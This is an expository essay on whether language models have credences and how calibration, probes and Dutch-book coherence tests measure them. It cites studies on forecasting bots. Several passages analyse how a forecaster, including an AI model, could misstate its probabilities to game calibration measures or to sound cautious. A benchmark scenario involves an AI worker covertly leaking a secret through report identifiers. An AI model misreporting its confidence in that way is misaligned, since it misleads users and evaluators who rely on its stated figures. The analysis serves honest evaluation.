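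Token probabilities are also hard to convert into a credence, because a credence concerns a proposition and a token is only a piece of text. After the question "Will the strike end by Friday?", a network might give "Yes" a probability of 0.55, "Sure" 0.15, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.08 and unrelated tokens 0.02. Taking "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.55. Adding "Sure", which means the same, gives 0.70. Dividing by the total for "Yes", "Sure" and "No", to exclude the unrelated tokens, gives 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78. But this also excludes "Probably", which expresses an opinion about the strike, and there is no obvious way to combine an 8 per cent chance of writing "Probably" with a 70 per cent chance of writing a plain yes. All these figures can also change if the user asks "Is it true that the strike will end by Friday?" instead.

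The best reply is that human credences are not much more consistent. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) describes an audience member objecting to the word "beliefs" in a talk about language models. The speaker answers that it is also unclear what people's beliefs are, or whether they are consistent. Keeling and Street themselves accept that a person with a credence of 0.95 may report anything from 93 to 97 per cent. Random variation and sensitivity to wording therefore do not show that models lack credences, unless they also show that people lack them.

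This reply answers a demand for exactness, but it does not explain how a spread of answers is connected to a credence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues provide part of the explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They found that models with only next-token training are remarkably well calibrated when calibration is measured by the meaning of sampled answers, so the spread carries information about how likely an answer is to be right. But a statistician could use that information even if the model never did, and whether it then counts as the model's credence depends on what a belief is.

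### Belief as interpretation and belief as representation

Interpretationists hold that an agent believes whatever we must attribute to it to make the best sense of its behaviour. We do this with a chess program when we say it thinks its queen is in danger. On this view, the assistant's credence is the number that best predicts everything it does about the port, including its orders, its advice and the figure it states.

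The 0.5 in the table is not necessarily the model's credence, because a choice depends on preferences as well as credences. A model with a credence of 0.7 that the strike will end expects to lose 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000 by waiting. It would still pay $5,000 for a detour if it thought a late delivery would cost the firm about another $6,700 in lost customers. An interpretationist has to infer the credence and the preferences together from many decisions. If no single number predicts those decisions well, the model has no definite credence about the strike.

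Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that stands for something in the world and plays the right part in producing behaviour. On this view, predicting a system's behaviour by attributing a belief to it doesn't show that it has the belief, since two systems could behave alike while only one has such a state. The 0.7 in the model's activations is then the leading candidate for a belief, but only if it plays the right part in producing the model's behaviour as well as allowing accurate predictions with a probe.

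Herrmann and Levinstein accept that, on many theories, belief does not require an internal representation. They look for one anyway, because researchers can inspect and alter every number in a network, while its behaviour offers little to interpret. A model cannot collect its winnings from a bet, for instance, and may not care about money. It was reasonable in 2024 to judge that chatbots' behaviour offered little to interpret, but an assistant that handles orders for weeks would offer more.

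Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** What the probe reads should be mostly right on matters that the model ought to know. If it reads credences, they should do well under a proper scoring rule.
- **Coherence.** The credences should roughly obey the laws of probability and stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. The probe should also work on compound sentences.
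- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading should work across subjects.
- **Use.** The model should draw on the representation when it produces its output.

No one can test a probe's accuracy on the port strike before Friday. Uniformity matters a great deal for unique events because researchers have to train the probe on settled facts, such as the locations of cities, and hope that it also works on strikes and treaties. Accuracy on settled facts can also mislead, because the probe may be detecting a different property, such as whether a statement is widely believed. Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of one type of probe fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences.

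Researchers can test whether degrees of belief are coherent without knowing any outcomes, and some networks seem able to pass. Betz and Richardson argue in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* that networks they trained on specially designed text hold coherent degrees of belief and revise them rationally. But coherence alone doesn't show that a probe has found the model's own credences, because the probe might be measuring the model's representation of what most people in some country believe, which could also be roughly coherent.

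To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can alter it and see what changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If an experimenter pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. In the port case, pushing "the strike will end by Friday" towards falsehood should lower the stated probability and raise the amount the model will pay for a detour. If only the stated probability changes, the probe may have found the number that the model was about to write.

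If a model had a representation that did well on all four requirements, its answer of "70 per cent" could be an accurate or inaccurate report of that representation. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open that models have no such representation, in which case they think it would be of little use to talk about models' beliefs. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites their requirements as a reason not to attribute a belief to a model on the basis of a single verbal report.

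### Where the candidates come apart

If a model had one credence per question and every method measured it imperfectly, the methods should at least roughly agree, but they often do not. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' stated confidence with how firmly they kept to their answers. The two measures diverged, and token probability only partly explained each.

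Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, compared the answers models gave to probability questions with the probabilities they assigned to tokens when continuing a text about the same situation. They tested ten models whose weights anyone can download, the most recent from 2025. In one example, 18 per cent of a hospital's health workers are on surgical wards. Anxiety affects 13 per cent of the surgical workers and 10 per cent of the others, while burnout affects 8 per cent and 16 per cent. Sam, a health worker at the hospital, therefore has about an 11 per cent chance of having anxiety (0.18 × 13 + 0.82 × 10) and about a 15 per cent chance of having burnout.

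Meta's Llama-3.3-70B chose 11 per cent as the probability of anxiety from a list of five options, with a token probability of 99.96 per cent. The researchers then gave it the same statistics and an unfinished reply saying that Sam was "most likely to suffer from". The model gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08 per cent as the next token. In the explanation that followed, it calculated 14.56 per cent for burnout and 10.54 per cent for anxiety, but still called anxiety the most likely.

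The 99.08 per cent is the probability the model gave to the word "anxiety", not a credence that Sam has anxiety. An ideal forecaster completing that sentence would put nearly all the probability on "burnout", because the correct completion is the most likely condition, not a sample of what might be wrong with Sam. So the model picked the wrong word, but the high probability is not a sign of overconfidence about Sam's health.

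The dice experiments by Mondal and colleagues are easier to interpret, since each face of a fair die should get a token probability of one sixth. Llama-3.3-70B came close to this for a single roll. When the text mentioned an earlier roll, which has no bearing on the next, the probabilities shifted towards or away from the number already rolled. A person inventing a list of dice rolls might make the same mistake and still know the odds. The token probabilities in these experiments measure how a model would continue a text about a die, which can differ from its answer when someone asks about the die.

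A model's answer can also change from one turn of a conversation to the next. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a guessing game. A model received ten numbers, secretly chose one and answered yes-or-no questions about it from a second model. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which number it had chosen. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4o changed its choice on 43 per cent of turns on average, and at least once in every game. When the ten items were named things instead of numbers, it changed its choice on 23 per cent of turns.

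These are older models, and a secret choice is not a credence about the world. Nothing in the conversation determines which number the model should name, whereas a model asked twice about the port can work from the same news both times. Luo and colleagues found that the models kept to their choice when the conversation stated it, which suggests that they did not retain an unstated choice from turn to turn. A model could still answer 70 per cent each time by working it out afresh, but the stability of its answer would then depend on the text it was given.

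### How much evidence stands behind the number

Two forecasters can give the same probability but differ in how readily they would change it. For example, one may have seen a coin land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, while the other has seen no tosses. If both began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, each should put the probability of heads on the next toss at (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of heads in the *n* tosses they have seen. Both should therefore say 50 per cent. If the next ten tosses all land heads, the first forecaster should move to 511/1,012, or about 50.5 per cent, and the second to 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

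In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. They measured both in nine downloadable models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Some prompts listed up to 64 coin tosses in order, such as HTHH, and others gave only the total heads and tails. Both formats give the same evidence, so they should produce the same belief. The researchers then added new tosses (sixteen by default), of which 25 or 75 per cent were heads, and measured how far the model's estimate moved.

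To calculate the weight, they fitted the new estimate as *c* + *a*π + *S*κ, where π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share in the new. The slope *a* measures how much of the old belief remains, and *S* measures how much the new tosses count. With *m* new tosses, the weight is *m* × *a* / *S*. An ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has *a* = 64/82 and *S* = 16/82, so the weight is 16 × 64/16 = 64, the number of old tosses.

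The models did not consistently come close to this. The table shows how much weight 64 tosses carried in three models' answers when they answered without written reasoning. The two questions were how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses and how probable heads was on the next toss.

| Model | Record, next hundred | Totals, next hundred | Record, next toss | Totals, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
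| Ideal observer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when shown as a record, and of 9 to 151 when shown as totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In a more direct test on six models, the researchers chose records and totals that had produced nearly the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four models, the estimate based on totals moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on a record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on totals, and in Qwen3-32B the two moved about equally.

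Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no count of their evidence and instead work out each answer by rereading the text. They tested this by inserting a belief directly into the models' activations, without any text to support it. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the inserted belief changed the prediction as a real record of tosses would. After sixteen new tosses, at most 24 per cent of the inserted difference remained, compared with 42 or 43 per cent of the difference produced by real records. A neutral passage about a library left the inserted difference in place, so the new evidence had reduced it. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, an inserted belief could last as well as one based on real records.

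Written reasoning largely removed the problem. When three of the models first wrote down the totals and added the new tosses, they gave 64 old tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the old tosses appeared as totals or as a record. Their answers followed the written total even when they had miscounted. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, although Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Sol gave totals only 55 to 73 per cent of the weight it gave a record.

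These results do not rule out credences in stronger models, and Li and colleagues cite a finding by Smolin and Wilder (2026) that a single hidden degree of belief predicts the outputs of strong models. But the results do show that two beliefs can differ even when their probabilities match. The port strike has no count of tosses to compare against, but a user can still add a news item, such as the union's rejection of an offer, and see how far the 70 per cent moves. If the assistant has said that it has very little to go on and the figure barely moves, that remark was wrong, even if 70 per cent was its credence.

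## Why can a calibration curve not show that a forecast is honest?

Nobody can check an assistant's 70 per cent forecast for a single port strike, but a tester can check the assistant's calibration over many events. Testers usually plot the result as a calibration curve.

To draw the curve, the tester groups forecasts with known outcomes by their stated probability. Each group becomes one point on a graph, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that occurred on the vertical axis. If the assistant gave 100 events a probability of 70 per cent and 62 of them occurred, the point is at 0.7 on the horizontal axis and 0.62 on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal.

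The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical gap between the curve's points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of events in each group. If the assistant also gave 300 events a 20 per cent chance and 66 of them (22 per cent) occurred, its ECE is (100 × 0.08 + 300 × 0.02) / 400 = 0.035.

A calibration curve uses only the probabilities the assistant stated and what happened. Two forecasters who give the same probabilities for the same events therefore get the same curve, whatever they believe.

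### A perfect curve made of false reports

Suppose a forecaster considers 100 unique events. It has a credence of 0.9 in 50 of them and 0.1 in the other 50, and these credences match how often the events occur: 45 of the first 50 happen, and 5 of the second 50. But it says "50 per cent" every time. Since 50 of the 100 events occur, its calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal and its ECE is zero, even though every report is 40 percentage points away from the forecaster's credence.

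The Brier score does penalise this forecaster. If it had stated its credences, it would have scored 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. It scores 0.5² = 0.25 by saying 50 per cent, which is much worse.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) explain such differences by splitting the Brier score into the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. Events given the same probability form a group. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of events in the group that occurred. The refinement score is the average squared gap between each outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not) and that share, so it is higher when groups are more mixed. A forecaster lowers the refinement score by separating likely events from unlikely ones. The probabilities it gives the groups affect only the calibration score.

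The table shows how this applies to four forecasters predicting the same 100 events. Each gives one probability to all 50 likely events and one to all 50 unlikely events.

| Forecaster | Credences | Stated probabilities | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Flat | 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
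| Timid | 0.7 and 0.3 | 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Rescaled | 0.7 and 0.3 | 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | No |

Flat, the forecaster from the example, has a poor Brier score, but that does not show that it is dishonest. A forecaster that knew only that about half the events would occur could have a credence of 0.5 in each of them. It would honestly say "50 per cent" a hundred times and get the same curve and Brier score as Flat.

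Timid is honest but badly calibrated. Its credences are too close to 50 per cent, so 90 per cent of its "70 per cent" events occur and only 10 per cent of its "30 per cent" events do. This gives it an ECE of 0.2. Ranking these forecasters by calibration would put Flat above Timid, even though Timid reports what it believes and is more accurate.

In practice, honest forecasters do even worse in this comparison, because outcomes rarely match good credences exactly. Suppose that 47 of the likely events and 3 of the unlikely ones occur. Candid's two groups are now off by 4 points each, in opposite directions, so its ECE is 0.04. Flat put all the events in one group, where the deviations cancel, so its ECE is still zero. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), this happens with every calibration measure known before it. Replacing a set of forecasts with their average never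 raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes, and often lowers it.

### Repairing the curve afterwards

Rescaled has the same credences as Timid, but a developer has noticed from its earlier forecasts that events it gives 70 per cent happen 90 per cent of the time, and events it gives 30 per cent happen 10 per cent of the time. The developer adds code that changes 70 to 90 and 30 to 10 before the user sees the answer. The user now gets the same figures that Candid gives, which are better than the originals, but none of them matches a credence that the model holds.

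Foster and Hart prove that this kind of repair works under very general conditions. Their simplest method replaces each forecast with the share of events that occurred on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same figure. If it has rained on 40 per cent of the days with a forecast of 70 per cent, the method changes the next forecast of 70 per cent to 40 per cent. In the long run this improves the Brier score by at least the original forecaster's calibration score, even if weather patterns change or an opponent chooses the weather to make the method fail. The method requires no knowledge of meteorology and uses the forecaster's opinion only to sort days into groups.

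Developers of forecasting bots make similar adjustments. In the bot tournaments run by the forecasting website Metaculus, many developers limit how close to 0 or 100 per cent a final forecast can go. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses, reports that in a survey from autumn 2025, this cap was the feature that best separated the more successful winners from the less successful ones (a correlation of 0.48). If a model gives 99.5 per cent and the program publishes 97, the tournament scores the 97.

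An adjusted forecast is honest only if the adjustment reflects a change in the model's own credence. If the model reads its record, concludes that it has been underconfident and comes to hold a credence of 0.9, then "90 per cent" is an honest report. If the code changes the figure to 90 per cent after the model has finished, theிfigure no longer reports the model's credence. The published numbers, and therefore the calibration curve, may be identical in both cases.

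### What a coherent forecaster expects of its own curve

There is a theoretical reason to expect honest forecasts to be calibrated. Dawid considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before forecasting the next day. A tester picks days to check by any rule that decides whether to include a day before its outcome is known. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain (assign probability 1) that, as the tester picks more days, the share of them with rain will approach the average forecast for them. Picking the days with a forecast near 70 per cent gives one point on the calibration curve.

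The proof relies on a coherent forecaster expecting its errors to average zero. Given everything it knows on Monday, it expects the difference between Tuesday's outcome and its forecast for Tuesday to be zero on average. If it expected the outcome to be higher than the forecast on average, it should already have raised the forecast. Over a long run, differences with this property cancel out.

Dawid found the result troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that it thinks tomorrow's maximum has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding. Over many days, the maximum exceeds the named temperature 80 per cent of the time. Anyone else would conclude that the forecaster guesses too low. But by its own probabilities, the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin, so it must attribute the record to bad luck. It cannot correct tomorrow's 50 per cent to 80 without being incoherent,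 because it would be giving one event two probabilities on the same information. Dawid thought a sensible forecaster should make the correction anyway, and wrote that his confidence in the universal applicability of coherence was "shaken".

He left open whether some coherent set of probabilities could take its own record into account and stay calibrated whatever happened. Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. For any forecasting method, he constructed a world in which the chance of rain always differs from the forecast. For example, when the forecast is 30 per cent, the chance of rain in that world is 80 per cent.

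In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot uses an even simpler opponent, who makes it snow if the forecast is below 50 per cent and prevents snow otherwise. He proves that, in a topological sense of "typical", each forecasting method is miscalibrated on typical sequences of weather, although a coherent forecaster is certain that it will be calibrated. He adds that the result makes little practical difference to a working statistician. Real weather does not respond to forecasts, though some political events might.

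Dawid's theorem implies that a coherent assistant that states its credences expects a good calibration curve. If the curve turns out badly, either the credences fitted the world poorly or the assistant did not state them, and the curve does not show which. The theorem also concerns an endless series of forecasts, and the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out in a published comment on it that no finite run of outcomes settles what happens in the limit.

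Dawid lets a tester choose which days to check, which makes some misreporting harder to hide. He noted that a forecaster could improve its apparent calibration by quoting false probabilities, but only to a limited extent, because its forecasts might not match the observed frequencies on other selections of days. A tester might guess in advance which of Flat's events are likely, perhaps because the governments concerned have already announced a date. If the tester picks exactly the 50 likely events, Flat's average forecast for them is 50 per cent, but 90 per cent of them occur. This proves that Flat's figures leave out available information, but not that Flat had the information and concealed it.

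### Calibration without any knowledge of the subject

A forecaster can even be certain of a good calibration curve without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart describe a 1998 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who showed that some procedures guarantee calibration in the long run, no matter what the weather does. This is consistent with Oakes's result because the procedures choose their forecasts partly at random, and the opponent has to fix the weather before seeing which forecast was chosen.

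One such procedure records how often it rained after each figure it has used. It looks for two neighbouring figures, say 40 and 41 per cent, where rain has been too frequent for the lower one and too rare for the higher one, and picks one of the two at random. Whether or not it then rains, the errors tend to balance, because the two figures' past errors are in opposite directions.

The procedure works from the record of past forecasts, so it doesn't require a belief about tomorrow's clouds. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) observes that methods of this kind often just settle on the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, and so give little help to anyone who has to make a decision. An assistant could use the same procedure to forecast strikes, treaties and mergers, and its calibration curve would be excellent in the long run without it ever needing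 a credence about a particular strike.

### Rewarding a good curve

A developer might be tempted to reward calibration because it is easy to measure. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1985 that a forecaster graded on calibration can have a reason to misstate its credences. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, which runs as follows with 300 events.

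Suppose a forecaster knows that, of 300 events, the first 100 are tosses of a fair coin, the next 100 will not happen, and the last 100 will. Its honest forecasts are 50, 0 and 100 per cent. If 56 of the 100 tosses land heads, an honest forecaster's "50 per cent" group is off by 6 percentage points through bad luck, which gives an ECE of 0.02. A strategic forecaster sees the 56 heads and says "50 per cent" for the next 12 events too, although it knows that they will not happen. Its "50 per cent" group now contains 56 occurrences in 112 events, so its ECE is zero even though 12 of its forecasts were dishonest. Its Brier score is worse than the honest forecaster's, at about 0.093 compared with 0.083.

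*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) began a systematic search for measures without this flaw. Measures can also reward dishonest forecasts that don't cancel earlier bad luck. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) found that U-Calibration, a measure designed to protect people who act on forecasts, gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate their uncertainty. An assistant trained to do well on such a measure would have a reason to move its stated probabilities towards 50 per cent.

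Gokul and colleagues prove that when forecasts are made one after another with feedback, any measure that gives calibrated forecasts a low error and miscalibrated ones a high error leaves some incentive to misreport. This is because honest forecasts occasionally look badly miscalibrated by chance. Suppose a forecaster gives heads a 50 per cent chance on each of ten fair coin tosses, and all ten land tails, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. The next ten events are certain to happen. If the forecaster honestly gives each of them 100 per cent, its record at 50 per cent remains no occurrences in ten. If it says 50 per cent instead, its record becomes ten occurrences in twenty, and it looks perfectly calibrated.

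Such histories are rare, so the remaining incentive can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which the most a forecaster can gain by lying shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. When a forecaster must give all its forecasts before learning any outcome, exactly truthful measures exist. These results are useful for designing rewards, but a measure that gives no reward for lying does not detect a forecaster that lies for another reason, such as pleasing the user.

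### Groups, decimals and small samples

A calibration curve describes groups of forecasts, and errors within a group can cancel out. Suppose an assistant says "70 per cent" about 50 treaties, of which 45 are signed on time, and about 50 mergers, of which 25 go through. Its point on the curve for 70 per cent lies exactly on the diagonal, since 70 of the 100 events occurred. But the forecasts were 20 points too low for treaties and 20 points too high for mergers. The tester could draw a separate curve for each subject, but there is no natural place to stop dividing the forecasts into smaller groups, which is the reference class problem again.

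The tester also has to decide which forecasts to group together. If an assistant says "50 per cent" about 100 events and 50 occur, its ECE is zero. If it adds a different meaningless decimal to each forecast, such as 50.013 or 49.987, and the tester groups only identical figures, every group contains one event. The share of events that occur in each group is then either 0 or 1, and the ECE rises to about 0.5. Testers usually avoid this by grouping all forecasts within a range, such as 45 to 55 per cent, but the result then depends on where they draw the boundaries.

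A curve also needs a lot of forecasts. Suppose an assistant's "70 per cent" events really occur 60 per cent of the time. How many would a tester need in order to notice? With *n* independent forecasts and a true rate of 0.7, the observed share has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*), or 0.458/√*n*. A tester who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm will object only if the share is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from 0.7. To catch a true rate of 0.6 in 80 per cent of cases, that threshold must also lie 0.84 standard deviations above 0.6, where the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*), or 0.490/√*n*. The two distances have to fit into the gap of 0.1:

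(1.96 × 0.458 + 0.84 × 0.490) / √*n* = 0.1

This gives √*n* ≈ 13.1, so the tester needs about 170 forecasts, all at 70 per cent. Detecting a gap of 5 points instead of 10 takes about 680 forecasts.

Few forecasting records are long enough to measure calibration precisely. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a Metaculus tournament with 297 scored questions. A bot that spread its forecasts evenly over ten groups would have about 30 in each. Even if its "70 per cent" forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the share of those events that happened could easily be anywhere from 54 to 86 per cent. This range holds only if the events are independent, but a single ceasefire might settle a dozen questions about the same war.

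Those 297 questions were all about events due between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Questions about 2040 have no outcomes yet, so they cannot be included in a calibration curve. An assistant with a good record on quarterly deliveries might be badly calibrated about the next fifteen years, where it has had no feedback and the causes are different.

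### What a good record is worth

If an assistant has a good curve over many similar questions, a user can take its next figure at face value when deciding how much to spend on insurance. A very bad curve shows that something is wrong with either the credences or the reports.

AI forecasters have good records on short-term questions, though the main comparisons measure accuracy rather than calibration. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals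 by 12 points.

A second comparison, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. It tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often concern one-off events. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity and notes that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer,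 but it is right that these questions are short-term.

These scores do not show whose opinion a system is giving. For its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A program that repeated the price would therefore have outscored most of the forecasters without forming any view about the events.

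### Questions with a known probability

Much of the difficulty with calibration curves is that they compare forecasts only with outcomes. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using three invented worlds in which the right probability can be calculated for every case. The cases concern whether a journal accepts a paper, a company defaults on its debts, or an AI worker has leaked a secret. Hidden factors determine each outcome, and a model reads a memo that reveals only some of them.

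In the third world, an AI worker files reports under identifiers of 16 random letters. Half the time it hides a secret letter in the identifier, at a position that depends on the type of report. One memo includes the identifier and the fact that the secret letter is in the range from *a* to *h*. The letter at the relevant position is *h*. A letter in that range was certain to appear there if the worker hid the secret, and had an 8 in 26 chance of appearing if it didn't. The two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the worker leaked the secret is 1 / (1 + 8/26), or about 76.5 per cent.

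The models were not told these rules. In the main comparison, 16 models each saw 25 solved memos from a world before estimating probabilities for new ones. Dai and colleagues scored each estimate by its KL divergence from the exact probability, which is the extra penalty a forecaster should expect under a logarithmic scoring rule for giving its own figure instead of the exact one. An estimate of 50 per cent for the leaked secret would score about 0.15, and only the exact probability would score zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on average in the world of journal papers, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two.

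In the benchmark's first world, journals accept 24.1 per cent of papers, so a model that assigns that probability to every paper is perfectly calibrated, even if a particular paper's exact probability of acceptance is 86 per cent. Conversely, when Dai and colleagues tested calibration within subgroups, such as theoretical papers, even the exact probabilities showed some error in every finite sample.

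Success in these invented worlds is only modest evidence about how well a model forecasts treaties and strikes. The solved memos come from the same process as the new ones, so they give the model a reference class, which a unique event lacks. The exact probability exists because the designers chose how often each hidden factor occurs, and nobody has done that for a real treaty. A model that does well has shown that it can weigh incomplete evidence, which forecasting a treaty also requires, but the skill may not transfer well even between invented worlds. When the number of solved memos rose from 0 to 50, the average error of GPT-5.6 Luna fell in the world of company debts but rose from 0.199 to 0.411 in the world of journal papers.

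Knowing the correct probability does not reveal the model's credence either. If a model gives a probability of 60 per cent for the leaked secret, Dai and colleagues can calculate that this is 16.5 points too low. But the model may have believed 60 per cent, or it may have believed the correct figure of 76.5 per cent and given 60 to sound cautious.

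## What do consistency checks on related questions show?

A tester can ask an assistant several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent, even without outcomes or exact probabilities to compare the forecasts with. This works for unique events, including those whose outcomes nobody will know for years.

### A guaranteed profit without any outcome

De Finetti's Dutch book on the result of a match is one case of a general theorem. Suppose an opponent can buy or sell tickets that pay 1 if an event occurs, at prices equal to the stated probabilities. For any finite set of events, the opponent can guarantee a profit if and only if the stated probabilities are incoherent.

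The first half of the proof covers coherent probabilities, which all follow from a single assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes. By that assignment, each ticket costs exactly its expected payout, so every combination of bets has an expected profit of zero. A combination that made money in every outcome would have an expected profit above zero, so there can't be one. The other half covers incoherent probabilities. Each list of probabilities can be treated as a point in space, and the coherent lists fill a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes. If a list lies outside this shape, a flat surface separates it from the shape, and the direction of that surface gives the stakes that let an opponent profit in every outcome.

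The opponent has to know which outcomes are possible, but not which one will happen. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested forecasts of stock returns this way. They divided the next day's return by the stock's usual daily movement (its standard deviation over the last 60 trading days) and asked how likely the result was to fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the range from −1 to 1. The last figure should be the sum of the other two, which is 0.7833. An opponent can therefore guarantee a profit by buying a third of a ticket on each narrow range and selling a third of a ticket on the wide one.

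| Bet | Paid or received now | Return from −1 to 0 | Return from 0 to 1 | Any other return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1/3 of "−1 to 0" | −0.1333 | +0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy 1/3 of "0 to 1" | −0.1278 | 0 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Sell 1/3 of "−1 to 1" | +0.2722 | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later payments cancel in every case, so the opponent keeps the 0.0111 collected at the start.

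With more events, a computer can search for the best bets. Let *pᵢ* be the stated probability of event *i*, *bᵢ* the stake on it (negative for a sale), and *Mᵢⱼ* 1 if event *i* occurs in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The opponent's profit in outcome *j* is the sum of *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*) over all events. The computer picks the stakes that make the lowest of these profits as high as possible, with the sizes of the stakes totaling at most 1. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly.

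The guaranteed profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the model's figures coherent, measured by the largest change to any one figure. In the example, this means raising the probabilities of both narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide one by 0.0111, giving about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which add up apart from rounding. To see why, suppose that some coherent forecast gave the true probabilities. The opponent would then do best to put the whole stake on the model's figure furthest from the truth, and the expected profit would be that gap. So for every coherent forecast, the guaranteed profit can be no more than the largest gap between its figures and the model's. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such contests, shows that the best guarantee equals the smallest of these largest gaps.

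So if a model's credences are coherent, at least one of its stated probabilities must differ from the matching credence by at least the guaranteed profit. In the example, that is 1.1 percentage points, a difference few users would mind.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each, giving 100 stock-days. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. They queried 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a total of 365,100 times. Most of these queries went to GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI.

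The mean guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even the lower figure is too large to come from rounding, which could produce at most 0.00005. If Mistral Small 3.2 had coherent credences about these stocks, the worst of its 14 reports on each stock-day differed from the matching credence by at least 20 percentage points on average.

The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models were usually also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed in coherence by more than chance would explain, while only 32 did in accuracy.

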